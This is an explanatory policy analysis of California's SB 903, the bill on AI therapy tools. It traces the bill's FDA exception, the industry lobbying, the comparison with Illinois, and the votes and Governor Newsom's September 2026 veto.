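Most of SB 903's rules for clinics kept a licensed professional between the software and the patient. The one exception allowed an AI tool to hold a therapeutic conversation with a patient, with no therapist checking its replies, if the FDA had authorized it for that use and it complied with the health privacy law HIPAA. This exception was odd because the bill's author said that AI could support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy, as CalMatters reported. Technology companies argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the strength of that argument depends partly on whether anyone could have used the exception.

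### How the exception changed

The January text already let patients talk to AI products that were FDA-approved and HIPAA-compliant, according to Reed Smith. The April amendments replaced this with a requirement that tools be "consistent with" FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software, as the Senate privacy committee's staff described it.

The April test was looser, because it would not have required the FDA to review the product. It also favored the wrong products, since the FDA's wellness guidance covers products like meditation apps, which promote a healthy lifestyle and do not claim to treat a disorder. A prescription app that treats depression would not fit the guidance, even if the FDA had reviewed it. In its April letter, the telehealth lobbying group ATA Action (2026) complained that the amendments had dropped the provision that let providers legally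 prescribe FDA-cleared products.

In June, Padilla restored the FDA requirement and added a much broader exemption. The bill would not apply to an AI tool that the FDA, or another responsible federal agency, had cleared, authorized or approved, as long as clinics used it for its approved purpose. ATA Action had asked for such an exemption in April and pointed to one in Colorado's AI law. In its June letter, ATA Action (2026) thanked Padilla's office for considering FDA-cleared products again.

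The broad exemption lasted less than four weeks. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee wrote that it "swallows" the narrower exception for tools that talk to patients. With cleared tools outside the bill, the narrower exception's HIPAA condition would never matter. Those tools could also have recorded therapy sessions without the consent that the bill required for other AI. Padilla agreed to delete the broad exemption, which was stricter than resolving the overlap by deleting the narrower exception.

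| Version | When AI could communicate therapeutically with patients | Broad exemption for FDA-authorized tools |
|---|---|---|
| January | The FDA has approved the product, and it complies with HIPAA | No |
| April | The tool is consistent with FDA guidance on wellness or clinical support software and complies with HIPAA | No |
| June | The FDA has approved the tool for that use, and it complies with HIPAA | Yes |
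| July and enrolled | The FDA has approved or cleared the tool for that use, and it complies with HIPAA; or a licensed professional reviews and approves | No |

The Senate's floor analyses from August and October, which CalMatters reproduces, misstated the final condition. They mixed the April and July wordings and described a tool "approved or cleared with the FDA guidance" on wellness products or clinical support software, which left it unclear what the FDA would have had to do.

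### What the enrolled text allowed

The July text made the exception more useful by adding the word "cleared". The FDA reserves the term "approval" for the highest-risk devices. It clears a lower-risk device if it is similar enough to one already on the market, and medical software often takes this path. A third path, De Novo, is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device that have no close equivalent. The first generative AI therapist would probably have taken the De Novo path.

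The enrolled text did not mention De Novo or use the general word "authorized", although the June exemption had. A licensing board would probably have counted a De Novo product anyway, but a company planning an expensive trial would have wanted that written into the law.

The July amendments also opened a second route by applying the words about review and approval to the whole list of restrictions. A tool without FDA authorization could then communicate with patients if a licensed professional approved. For example, AI could draft a check-in message for a therapist to read before it was sent. This would not have worked for a conversation in which the patient expects an answer within seconds, unless the bill allowed a therapist to approve the whole tool in advance, and the August amendments made that interpretation hard to defend.

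A larger problem was that the FDA exception covered only one of the five restricted activities, communicating with patients, according to GovBuddy's copy of the enrolled text. Even an FDA-cleared tool needed a professional's approval to make therapeutic decisions, produce recommendations or detect emotions.

Suppose a patient tells a cleared chatbot that she has had a terrible week, and it drops the planned exercise to ask what happened. The chatbot has arguably detected her emotional state and made a therapeutic decision. Read literally, the bill let the chatbot talk to her but not react to how she felt. The June text avoided this problem because its broad exemption covered everything a cleared tool did. The committee's staff described deleting that exemption as a way to remove an overlap, and they may not have noticed how little the remaining exception let a conversational product do.

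The HIPAA condition limited the exception further. HIPAA applies to health care providers, health plans and the companies that handle patient information for them. A clinic that offers its patients a chatbot can by contract require the chatbot's maker to follow HIPAA. A company that sells an app directly to the public usually falls outside HIPAA, so it is unclear what compliance would mean for it. The exception therefore suited products that a clinic supplies or a doctor prescribes.

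### Whether any product could qualify

ATA Action wrote in its April letter that the FDA had cleared the first prescription "digital therapeutic" in 2017 and more than 20 since. These are software treatments that patients use on a phone, computer or virtual reality headset. It is unclear from this figure how many chatbots could have used the exception, because ATA Action did not say how many of the products treat mental illness. It also described them as using "artificial intelligence and other technologies", which could include programs that follow a fixed script.

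When the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had not authorized any. The committee, which only advises the FDA, considered hypothetical products, including a chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinicians' decisions, but neither document provides a way to get a chatbot authorized as a treatment.

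ATA Action did not name an authorized generative chatbot in its letters of April and June 2026, though it had good reason to. If none had been authorized by September, the exception was of no immediate use to companies building generative AI therapists. It would have helped makers of older digital therapeutics if their products counted as AI.

#### Woebot's closure

Woebot, a scripted therapy chatbot launched in 2017, shows how hard FDA authorization can be to get. Its consumer app had served about 1.5 million people when it closed in 2025. Relying on a report by the health news outlet STAT, the Assembly privacy committee's staff attributed the closure to problems with the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization and growing competition from language models such as ChatGPT. STAT reported that Woebot's founder thought AI was moving faster than regulators.

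A company that claims its product treats depression has to satisfy the FDA, while a general-purpose chatbot offered without that claim can reach the same users without any review. SB 903 would not have changed this, because its advertising ban did not cover ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

Woebot closed before Illinois restricted AI therapy, so it is a poor example of state law harming innovation. Its closure is better evidence against relying on the FDA as the only gatekeeper. If one of the best-known companies in the field could not get a scripted product through the FDA's process, a small company with a less predictable generative product may not try.

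To get authorization for a chatbot, a company would normally need a trial in which the chatbot treats patients. SB 903 could have made such trials harder to run because its research exemption did not cover a company's in-house trials. A company could have paid a university to run the trial instead.

FDA review still has merit as a test because its requirements address several of the dangers that the bill's sponsors described. ATA Action pointed out that authorized products must meet standards for quality and cybersecurity and that their makers must report harmful events.

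### What companies wanted instead

The companies and trade groups that opposed SB 903 wanted different things. In the letters that committee staff quoted, they mostly defended clinicians' freedom to use AI and said less in defense of software that treats patients on its own.

#### TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce jointly wrote that the bill constrained clinicians in their continuing relationships with patients, "even where the clinician retains full responsibility for care". In the same passage, quoted by CalMatters, they wrote that the bill "prohibits or severely limits" many widely accepted uses of AI, but did not name any. By July, "prohibits" was mostly too strong, because the bill allowed AI to do all five restricted tasks if a licensed professional approved. TechNet's separate complaint about intake tools was more specific.

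Their point about responsibility is serious. If a psychologist has to answer for a patient's care anyway, the state might reasonably let her decide how much checking a tool needs. But holding her responsible afterward does not help a patient the tool has already harmed, and a patient may never learn that AI was involved.

#### ATA Action

ATA Action's members include hospital systems, health insurers, drug manufacturers, makers of digital therapeutics and companies that sell digital health services directly to consumers. It had also opposed the AI therapy laws in Illinois and Nevada, but it was the most constructive of the opponents whose letters are public. In June it called the latest changes "a significant step in the right direction" and sent the Assembly its own draft wording.

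| What ATA Action asked for in June | Enrolled text |
|---|---|
| Let AI judge how urgently someone needs therapy if a licensed professional approves | Adopted, but AI also needed approval to judge the kind and level of care |
| State that advising someone to see a professional is not triage | Largely adopted in August |
| Remove the restriction on detecting emotions | Not removed, but AI could do this with approval |
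| Let clinicians use AI as their license and the standard of care allow | Not adopted |

ATA Action preferred to remove the triage rules entirely, but as a compromise its draft accepted having a clinician approve decisions about urgency. This is close to the "bottleneck" TechNet complained about. The July amendments gave ATA Action much of what it had asked for, but it remained on the list of opponents.

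ATA Action objected to the emotion rule on safety grounds, arguing that AI barred from detecting mental states might not recognize suicidal thoughts or direct the patient to emergency help. It added that many states were considering laws that would require this ability. California already had such a law for companion chatbots, SB 243. The June text could therefore have forbidden a clinic's software from doing what state law required of a companion app. The July approval rule reduced this conflict but did not remove it, because an urgent alert to staff might still have had to wait for approval.

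The last request in the table, from ATA Action, was the broadest. Under its proposal, a psychologist could have told a patient to talk to a chatbot every evening, and that decision would have been held to the standard of care, as with any other treatment. The standard of care is what a competent professional would do in the same situation. Unlike a fixed list of restrictions, this rule would adapt as tools improve. But a standard of care develops from experience, and for a new kind of chatbot there may be no agreed standard for years. During that time, a board would have difficulty proving that a therapist had used the chatbot badly.

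ATA Action also had a commercial interest in an exemption for FDA-authorized products, which would have helped the members who make them compete with cheaper apps that nobody has reviewed. In arguing for the exemption, it came close to the sponsors' position, warning that unregulated apps "may compromise patient data while making unproven health claims".

#### Teladoc and TimelyCare

Teladoc Health, a large telehealth company, also wanted licensed clinicians to choose their own tools. The Assembly privacy committee's staff did not quote the reasons of TimelyCare, which provides virtual care to college students, so it is unclear which amendment would have satisfied it. Both companies employ or contract with clinicians, so the rules on review, consent and employers' responsibility would have affected them directly.

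#### Makers of mental health apps

CalMatters does not list the companies with the most to lose from the advertising ban, including Wysa, Abby, OpenAI, Character.AI and Slingshot AI, which makes the therapy chatbot Ash, among the bill's supporters or opponents. The sponsors had named Wysa and Abby as examples of the problem. Their absence from the list does not establish what the companies thought of the bill, since a company may leave lobbying to a trade association or decide that a bill does not apply to it.

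One developer, Stephanie Levitt, discussed her product in connection with the bill. Levitt, a licensed therapist and co-founder of AI Powered Therapist, said the platform helps people between therapy sessions and does not replace a therapist (Vargas, 2026, *What AI mental health support looks like as California sets new limits*). It helps users work through worrying thoughts, including by interpreting stressful text messages, and has guidelines for recognizing when someone may need more help. In the remarks Vargas reported, Levitt did not say whether she supported SB 903.

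Her product would have been hard to classify under the bill. If a user's manager writes "We need to talk tomorrow," the app suggests harmless explanations and asks what evidence the user has that she is about to lose her job. If the user is merely nervous, this looks like general wellness guidance, which the bill did not restrict. But if a therapist recommended the app to treat the user's anxiety disorder, the exchange is close to a standard exercise in cognitive behavioral therapy. The therapist would then have needed to approve the app's replies, or the FDA would have needed to clear the app.

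The name "AI Powered Therapist" could also have caused trouble, because it might describe either a human therapist who uses AI or a chatbot that is a therapist. If the product met the definition of a companion chatbot, a licensing board could have taken the second reading and treated the name as a violation, whatever Levitt said about the product's purpose.

ATA Action argued more generally for AI tools used between sessions. In April it warned that the bill's definition of psychotherapeutic communication could prevent providers from using AI for patient check-ins or online journals, even when the provider reads what the patient writes. Padilla narrowed the definition in June, but that helped wellness apps more than therapists, because a journal that a therapist gives a patient is usually part of treatment.

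### The innovation argument

Opponents used "innovation" to cover several claims, the most concrete of which was about training data. The April text banned companies from training AI on psychotherapy data, and ATA Action replied that models need high-quality data and would "plateau" without it. It agreed that companies should use sensitive data only with a patient's explicit consent, but saw no reason for a complete ban, since California's medical privacy law already lets patients consent to disclosure. Padilla dropped the separate ban in June, so this claim no longer applied to the bill that passed.

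Another claim was that unclear definitions discourage clinics from using legal tools. This was plausible both before and after the bill was amended. A hospital lawyer who cannot tell whether an app "detects emotions" will probably advise against buying it, and the app's maker loses a customer even if a board would never have objected. The amendments fixed several ambiguities, but not the problem with the FDA exception.

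Opponents' broadest claim was that restrictions would keep good products from being developed. Neither ATA Action's letters nor TechNet's published remarks included evidence for this, such as a canceled product or a company that had decided not to enter a market. Such evidence is hard to collect, because nobody can count the apps that a law prevented. But Illinois had already passed a stricter law, so opponents could have looked for examples there.

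### Illinois as a test

Illinois's law, enacted in August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative and supplementary support, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions or make therapeutic decisions on its own. They must review any treatment plan it produces. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

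SB 903 began as a near copy of the Illinois law and ended up considerably more permissive. The Illinois law has no exception for FDA-authorized products, an omission ATA Action counted among its main flaws, and it prohibits AI communication and emotion detection even with a therapist's approval. If such restrictions suppress useful products, the effect should be easier to see in Illinois than it would have been in California.

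At least one product, Slingshot AI's Ash, did withdraw. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash had become unavailable in Illinois and that the app urged people there to complain to their legislators. Slingshot AI argued that the Illinois law had banned apps like Ash while leaving riskier, unregulated chatbots alone. That argument does not establish the company's view of SB 903.

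The same report said that another company, Earkick, had stopped calling its mental health chatbot a counselor and begun calling it a chatbot for self-care. The timing suggests that the new state laws played a part, though the company may have had other reasons. Some other app makers changed nothing while they waited to learn how states would interpret the laws.

These reactions only partly support the innovation argument. Ash's withdrawal left people in Illinois with less choice, but Earkick's new label suggests that a company can keep its product and drop the claim. That would satisfy critics of deceptive marketing, but not those who think the conversations are dangerous. SB 903's ban would probably have led to more relabeling than withdrawal, because it depended heavily on what companies said about their chatbots.

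Two companies' decisions do not show whether people in Illinois are better or worse off. A former Ash user might have found a therapist, switched to ChatGPT or stopped looking for help. If many switched to ChatGPT, the safety test that Ash's maker helped run suggests they may be less safe. A useful study would compare people in Illinois with similar people in a neighboring state, before and after August 2025, and measure their chatbot use, time to a first therapy appointment and emergency visits.

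ATA Action did not cite any such effect. In its June letter, ten months after the Illinois law took effect, the group criticized the law's wording but did not mention any patient who had lost care or any clinic that had given up a tool. In the letters that committee staff quoted, the sponsors did not cite Illinois as proof that a ban protects people either.

Other states have taken different approaches that could be compared in the future. In 2025, Nevada passed a law that bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care, while Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are not human and restricted what companies may do with users' data. CalMatters reported that a handful of states had followed Illinois with similar restrictions by August 2026. California has about three times the population of Illinois, so a company that could afford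 to leave Illinois might have found it worthwhile to redesign its product for California.

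## The final amendments, the votes and the veto

By August, SB 903 had seven organized opponents but almost no opposition among lawmakers. On 21 August the Assembly voted 55 to 17 to suspend one of its rules, then amended the bill for the last time, according to LegiScan. The 17 votes against suspending the rule are weak evidence of opposition to the bill itself, since only one member voted against the bill nine days later.

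### The changes of 21 August

The amendments made four main changes:

- Without prior approval, AI could advise a person in distress to see a professional, give and score a standard questionnaire, and handle appointments.
- The limit on AI to administrative and supplementary support no longer conflicted with the list of tasks that AI could do with approval.
- Licensing boards could not discipline clinicians for violations that came solely from a tool their employer required.
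- The director of the Department of Consumer Affairs would choose the responsible board in unclear cases.

The official history does not record who asked for each change, but some match earlier requests or concerns. In June, ATA Action had asked for the exemption for advice, and in May, the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences had raised the question of jurisdiction. The exemptions for questionnaires and appointments partly addressed the medical and hospital associations' complaint about screening and scheduling tools. The protection from discipline would have helped NUHW members who work for large employers, though that does not show the union requested it.

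In GovBuddy's copy of the enrolled text, the questionnaire exemption covers only a "standardized screening questionnaire" with standardized scoring rules, so a clinic could not have relied on it for an intake form it had written itself. The software also could not use the score to "advise" on the patient's condition. A website that immediately told a patient that her score meant moderately severe depression might therefore have broken the rule, even though the same information is printed on many paper versions of the questionnaire.

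The exemption for advice was limited too, applying only when someone had "articulated" serious concerns. Software that inferred distress from a caller's voice would still have needed a clinician's approval to detect it.

Lawmakers drafted the protection from discipline more broadly. A board could otherwise have argued that a violation never comes "solely" from a tool, because the therapist also chose to use it, but the amendment stated that required use does not count as a cause of the violation. It also covered tools required by a "contracting entity", which would have protected therapists who contract with telehealth companies.

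The official summary of the enrolled text leaves out most of this, including the exemptions and the protection from discipline. It still describes a bill under which AI could not perform "certain acts" without a professional's approval. The Legislature's lawyers wrote a summary for each version of the bill, and CalMatters reproduces them.

None of the seven opponents became neutral, judging by the Senate's final list of positions. In April, the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* already listed the association's position, taken through a coalition, as "oppose unless amended". The August changes kept the approval requirement for triage decisions, which TechNet had called a "bottleneck".

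### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill on 30 August by 74 votes to 1, with four members absent. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments the next day, 40 to 0. LegiScan lists ten committee and floor votes on the bill between April and August, in which lawmakers cast only two votes against it, one on the Assembly floor and one in the Assembly privacy committee on 1 July.

The Office of Senator Steve Padilla gave the Assembly vote as 71 to 4. Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk* repeats that figure, but it took its account from the press release. Both counts total 75 votes, so three members may have changed their votes from no to yes after the first tally, or the press office may have made a mistake. Neither the release nor the official history explains the difference, and the bill passed easily on either count.

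These margins overstate how much agreement there was, and the opponents still had the governor to persuade.

### September on the governor's desk

The Legislature sent SB 903 to Governor Newsom on 9 September, and he had until the end of the month to act. Any bill he neither signed nor vetoed by then would become law without his signature, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

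The sponsors had begun their public appeal as soon as the bill passed. Le Ondra Clark Harvey of the California Behavioral Health Association urged Newsom to sign it, arguing that it balanced consumer protection with access to tools that help behavioral health workers. Scott Parker, head of the California Psychological Association, said AI would support professionals rather than replace them. NUHW's Benjamin Eichert called for "meaningful human oversight" in every high-stakes use of AI. All three presented the bill as necessary for using AI well, which was probably more likely to persuade a governor worried about overregulation than a warning about dangerous chatbots.

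Union leaders were also campaigning for a wider set of nine AI bills and said that Newsom's decisions would affect their support if he ran for president, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). Newsom signed seven and vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers.

One of the two was almost certainly AB 2575, and the other was probably SB 903. Newsom vetoed both on 30 September. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* lists AB 2575 as one of two bills sponsored by the California Nurses Association. A health workers' union had co-sponsored SB 903, and the state labor federation supported it.

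### Newsom's reasons

Azra Bihorac, who writes the site Nonalgorithmic, summarized the veto message in an essay on 6 October. By her account, Newsom objected that the bill's restrictions were too broad, for example in requiring direct approval of routine screening decisions. He also invited further work on protecting professional judgment without the bill's full set of requirements.

His example closely matches the argument about access that TechNet and the medical and hospital associations made. The wider complaint about breadth resembles what TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote in their joint letter about limits on accepted uses of AI.

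Bihorac does not mention the opponents' other main objections, which were that licensing law already forbade psychotherapy by AI, that clinicians should choose their own tools, and that restrictions would discourage innovation. But she summarizes Newsom's message in only two sentences, so he may have raised some of them too.

She also reports no objection to the ban on advertising chatbots as therapists, which had attracted much less opposition than the rules for clinics. A California governor can strike out individual items only in spending bills, so Newsom had to accept or reject SB 903 as a whole. If his concerns were only about clinics, the advertising ban failed because Padilla had put it in the same bill. Separate bills might have produced a different result, although the sponsors would have risked losing the clinical rules without getting anything in return.

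#### The other decisions of 30 September

AB 2575 would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment. It would also have made it harder for a defendant to escape liability by arguing that the clinician should have overridden a bad recommendation.

Newsom objected that the first of these provisions would make the Labor Commissioner, who handles workplace complaints, decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. His message did not discuss the liability provision, according to Bihorac.

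The vetoes of SB 903 and AB 2575 left employed therapists without two proposed protections. The first bill would have protected them from a licensing board if their employer's software broke the rules, and the second from their employer if they refused to follow the software. Bihorac argued that giving clinicians the final judgment does not settle what happens when they have to resist a system that their hospital has bought and encouraged everyone to use. Even if the law protects her independence, a therapist with a full caseload and a manager who trusts the software may find it hard to disagree with it.

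Business opposition alone does not explain the veto. On the same day, Newsom signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. WilmerHale reported that the Chamber of Commerce had led the opposition to that bill too and complained of "overly broad definitions".

SB 947 and SB 903 both required human involvement in decisions made with AI, but SB 903 was more prescriptive. Under SB 947, employers may not rely "solely" on software but have some choice about how a manager takes part. SB 903 specified which outputs needed approval and who could give it. Newsom seems to have been more willing to accept a general duty than a required step for each decision. That would fit his reported objection, but a few bills are not enough to establish a pattern.

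### Reactions to the veto

The labor leaders Johnson quoted were mostly pleased with Newsom's decisions overall. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said he was "catching up" with public opinion on AI. She said more work remained, "especially to regulate AI in healthcare", and called for human oversight of the technology. She did not name SB 903, but the bill was mainly about oversight of health care AI.

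Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called it "a historic day in California". Her union had lost AB 2575 but won AB 1979, the more general of its two bills.

Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' telephone calls at Kaiser, was unhappy about the vetoes but called the signed bills "a big win for us". Her hoarse voice had caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. SB 903 would not have solved that problem for her, because it required approval when AI judged emotions in connection with psychotherapy or triage and was not designed to regulate how an employer scores its telephone staff.

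### What applies without SB 903

California still regulates much of what SB 903 covered, but through several laws with different purposes.

| Subject | SB 903 | Law without it |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a chatbot as a therapist | Banned for companion chatbots | AB 489 bars implying that a licensed human provides the care; licensing laws bar unlicensed practice |
| AI in triage | A licensed professional approves each decision | AB 1979 bars AI from performing licensed functions on its own |
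| Recording therapy with AI | The patient is told the tool's purpose and consents | The state's general privacy law usually requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording |
| Tools that an employer requires | Some protection from board discipline | No equivalent in the bills Newsom signed on clinical AI |
| Confidentiality | Restates the state's medical privacy law | The same law applies, and AB 1979 extends it to health care chatbots |
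| Minors who use companion chatbots | No special rule | SB 243 and SB 1119 |

The largest gap is in advertising, since the words "AI therapist" in an advertisement may still not be enough for a board to act.

#### AB 1979

AB 1979, which applies to medicine generally, is the closest substitute for SB 903's clinical rules. It requires a hospital to take "reasonable steps" to preserve clinicians' judgment. A hospital might do this by training its staff and making recommendations easy to override. A clinician would not necessarily have to approve each recommendation before the patient sees it.

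This gives clinics more freedom than SB 903 would have, but makes violations harder to identify. Under SB 903, an investigator could have checked whether a clinic had a record of a professional approving a triage decision. Judging whether a hospital's steps were reasonable is harder, especially if its therapists rarely disagree with the software. They might agree because the software is accurate, or because they have no time to check it.

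AB 1979's confidentiality provision could matter outside clinics because it brings health care chatbots under California's medical privacy law. Whether it protects someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot depends on what counts as a health care chatbot. An app sold for treating depression fits that description much more clearly than ChatGPT does.

Newsom also signed SB 503, which requires companies that develop or use certain AI systems to identify, document and reduce specified risks of bias. Companies that use them must also keep monitoring them. If an intake tool regularly underestimated how ill Spanish-speaking patients were, and the law covered that risk, a clinic using the tool would have to look for the problem and reduce it. SB 903 relied on clinicians to notice such errors one patient at a time, and a clinician who sees only a few of the cases could easily miss the pattern.

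#### SB 1119

Newsom had signed SB 1119 on 10 September, almost three weeks before the veto. The law adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots and requires the companies that run the chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent or guardian on the child's behalf. WilmerHale found no similar right to sue in the other new AI and privacy laws it reviewed, which leave enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general.

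Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the child safety bills signed that day also limit chatbot sessions. Such limits could matter in cases like those in the best-known lawsuits, where teenagers talked to chatbots for months.

SB 1119 is better suited to those cases than SB 903's advertising ban was. Its protections depend on the user's age, so a company cannot avoid them by calling its product a companion instead of a therapist. Parents also do not have to wait for a licensing board to act. But a child safety audit will not show whether a chatbot can treat depression, and the law does little for a 30-year-old user with delusions.

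### No override, and no successor yet

The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 903 had passed with more than enough votes, 74 in the Assembly and 40 in the Senate, but LegiScan's history lists no override attempt. Overrides are rare in California.

The legislative calendar made an override less likely. Lawmakers had finished their regular work on 31 August, a month before the veto. A joint rule gives them 60 days to consider a veto, not counting days when both houses are in recess (California State Assembly, 2024). The recess would have paused the 60-day count, but the two-year session ended on 30 November. CalMatters still listed the veto as pending in early December, although the bill had expired with the session.

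Legislators would need a new bill to revive the proposal, and they could not introduce one before the next session opens on 7 December. Newsom's invitation to keep working on the issue may matter little by the time a new bill passes, because 2026 was his last scheduled session as governor. The next governor could object to different parts of the bill or sign the same text.
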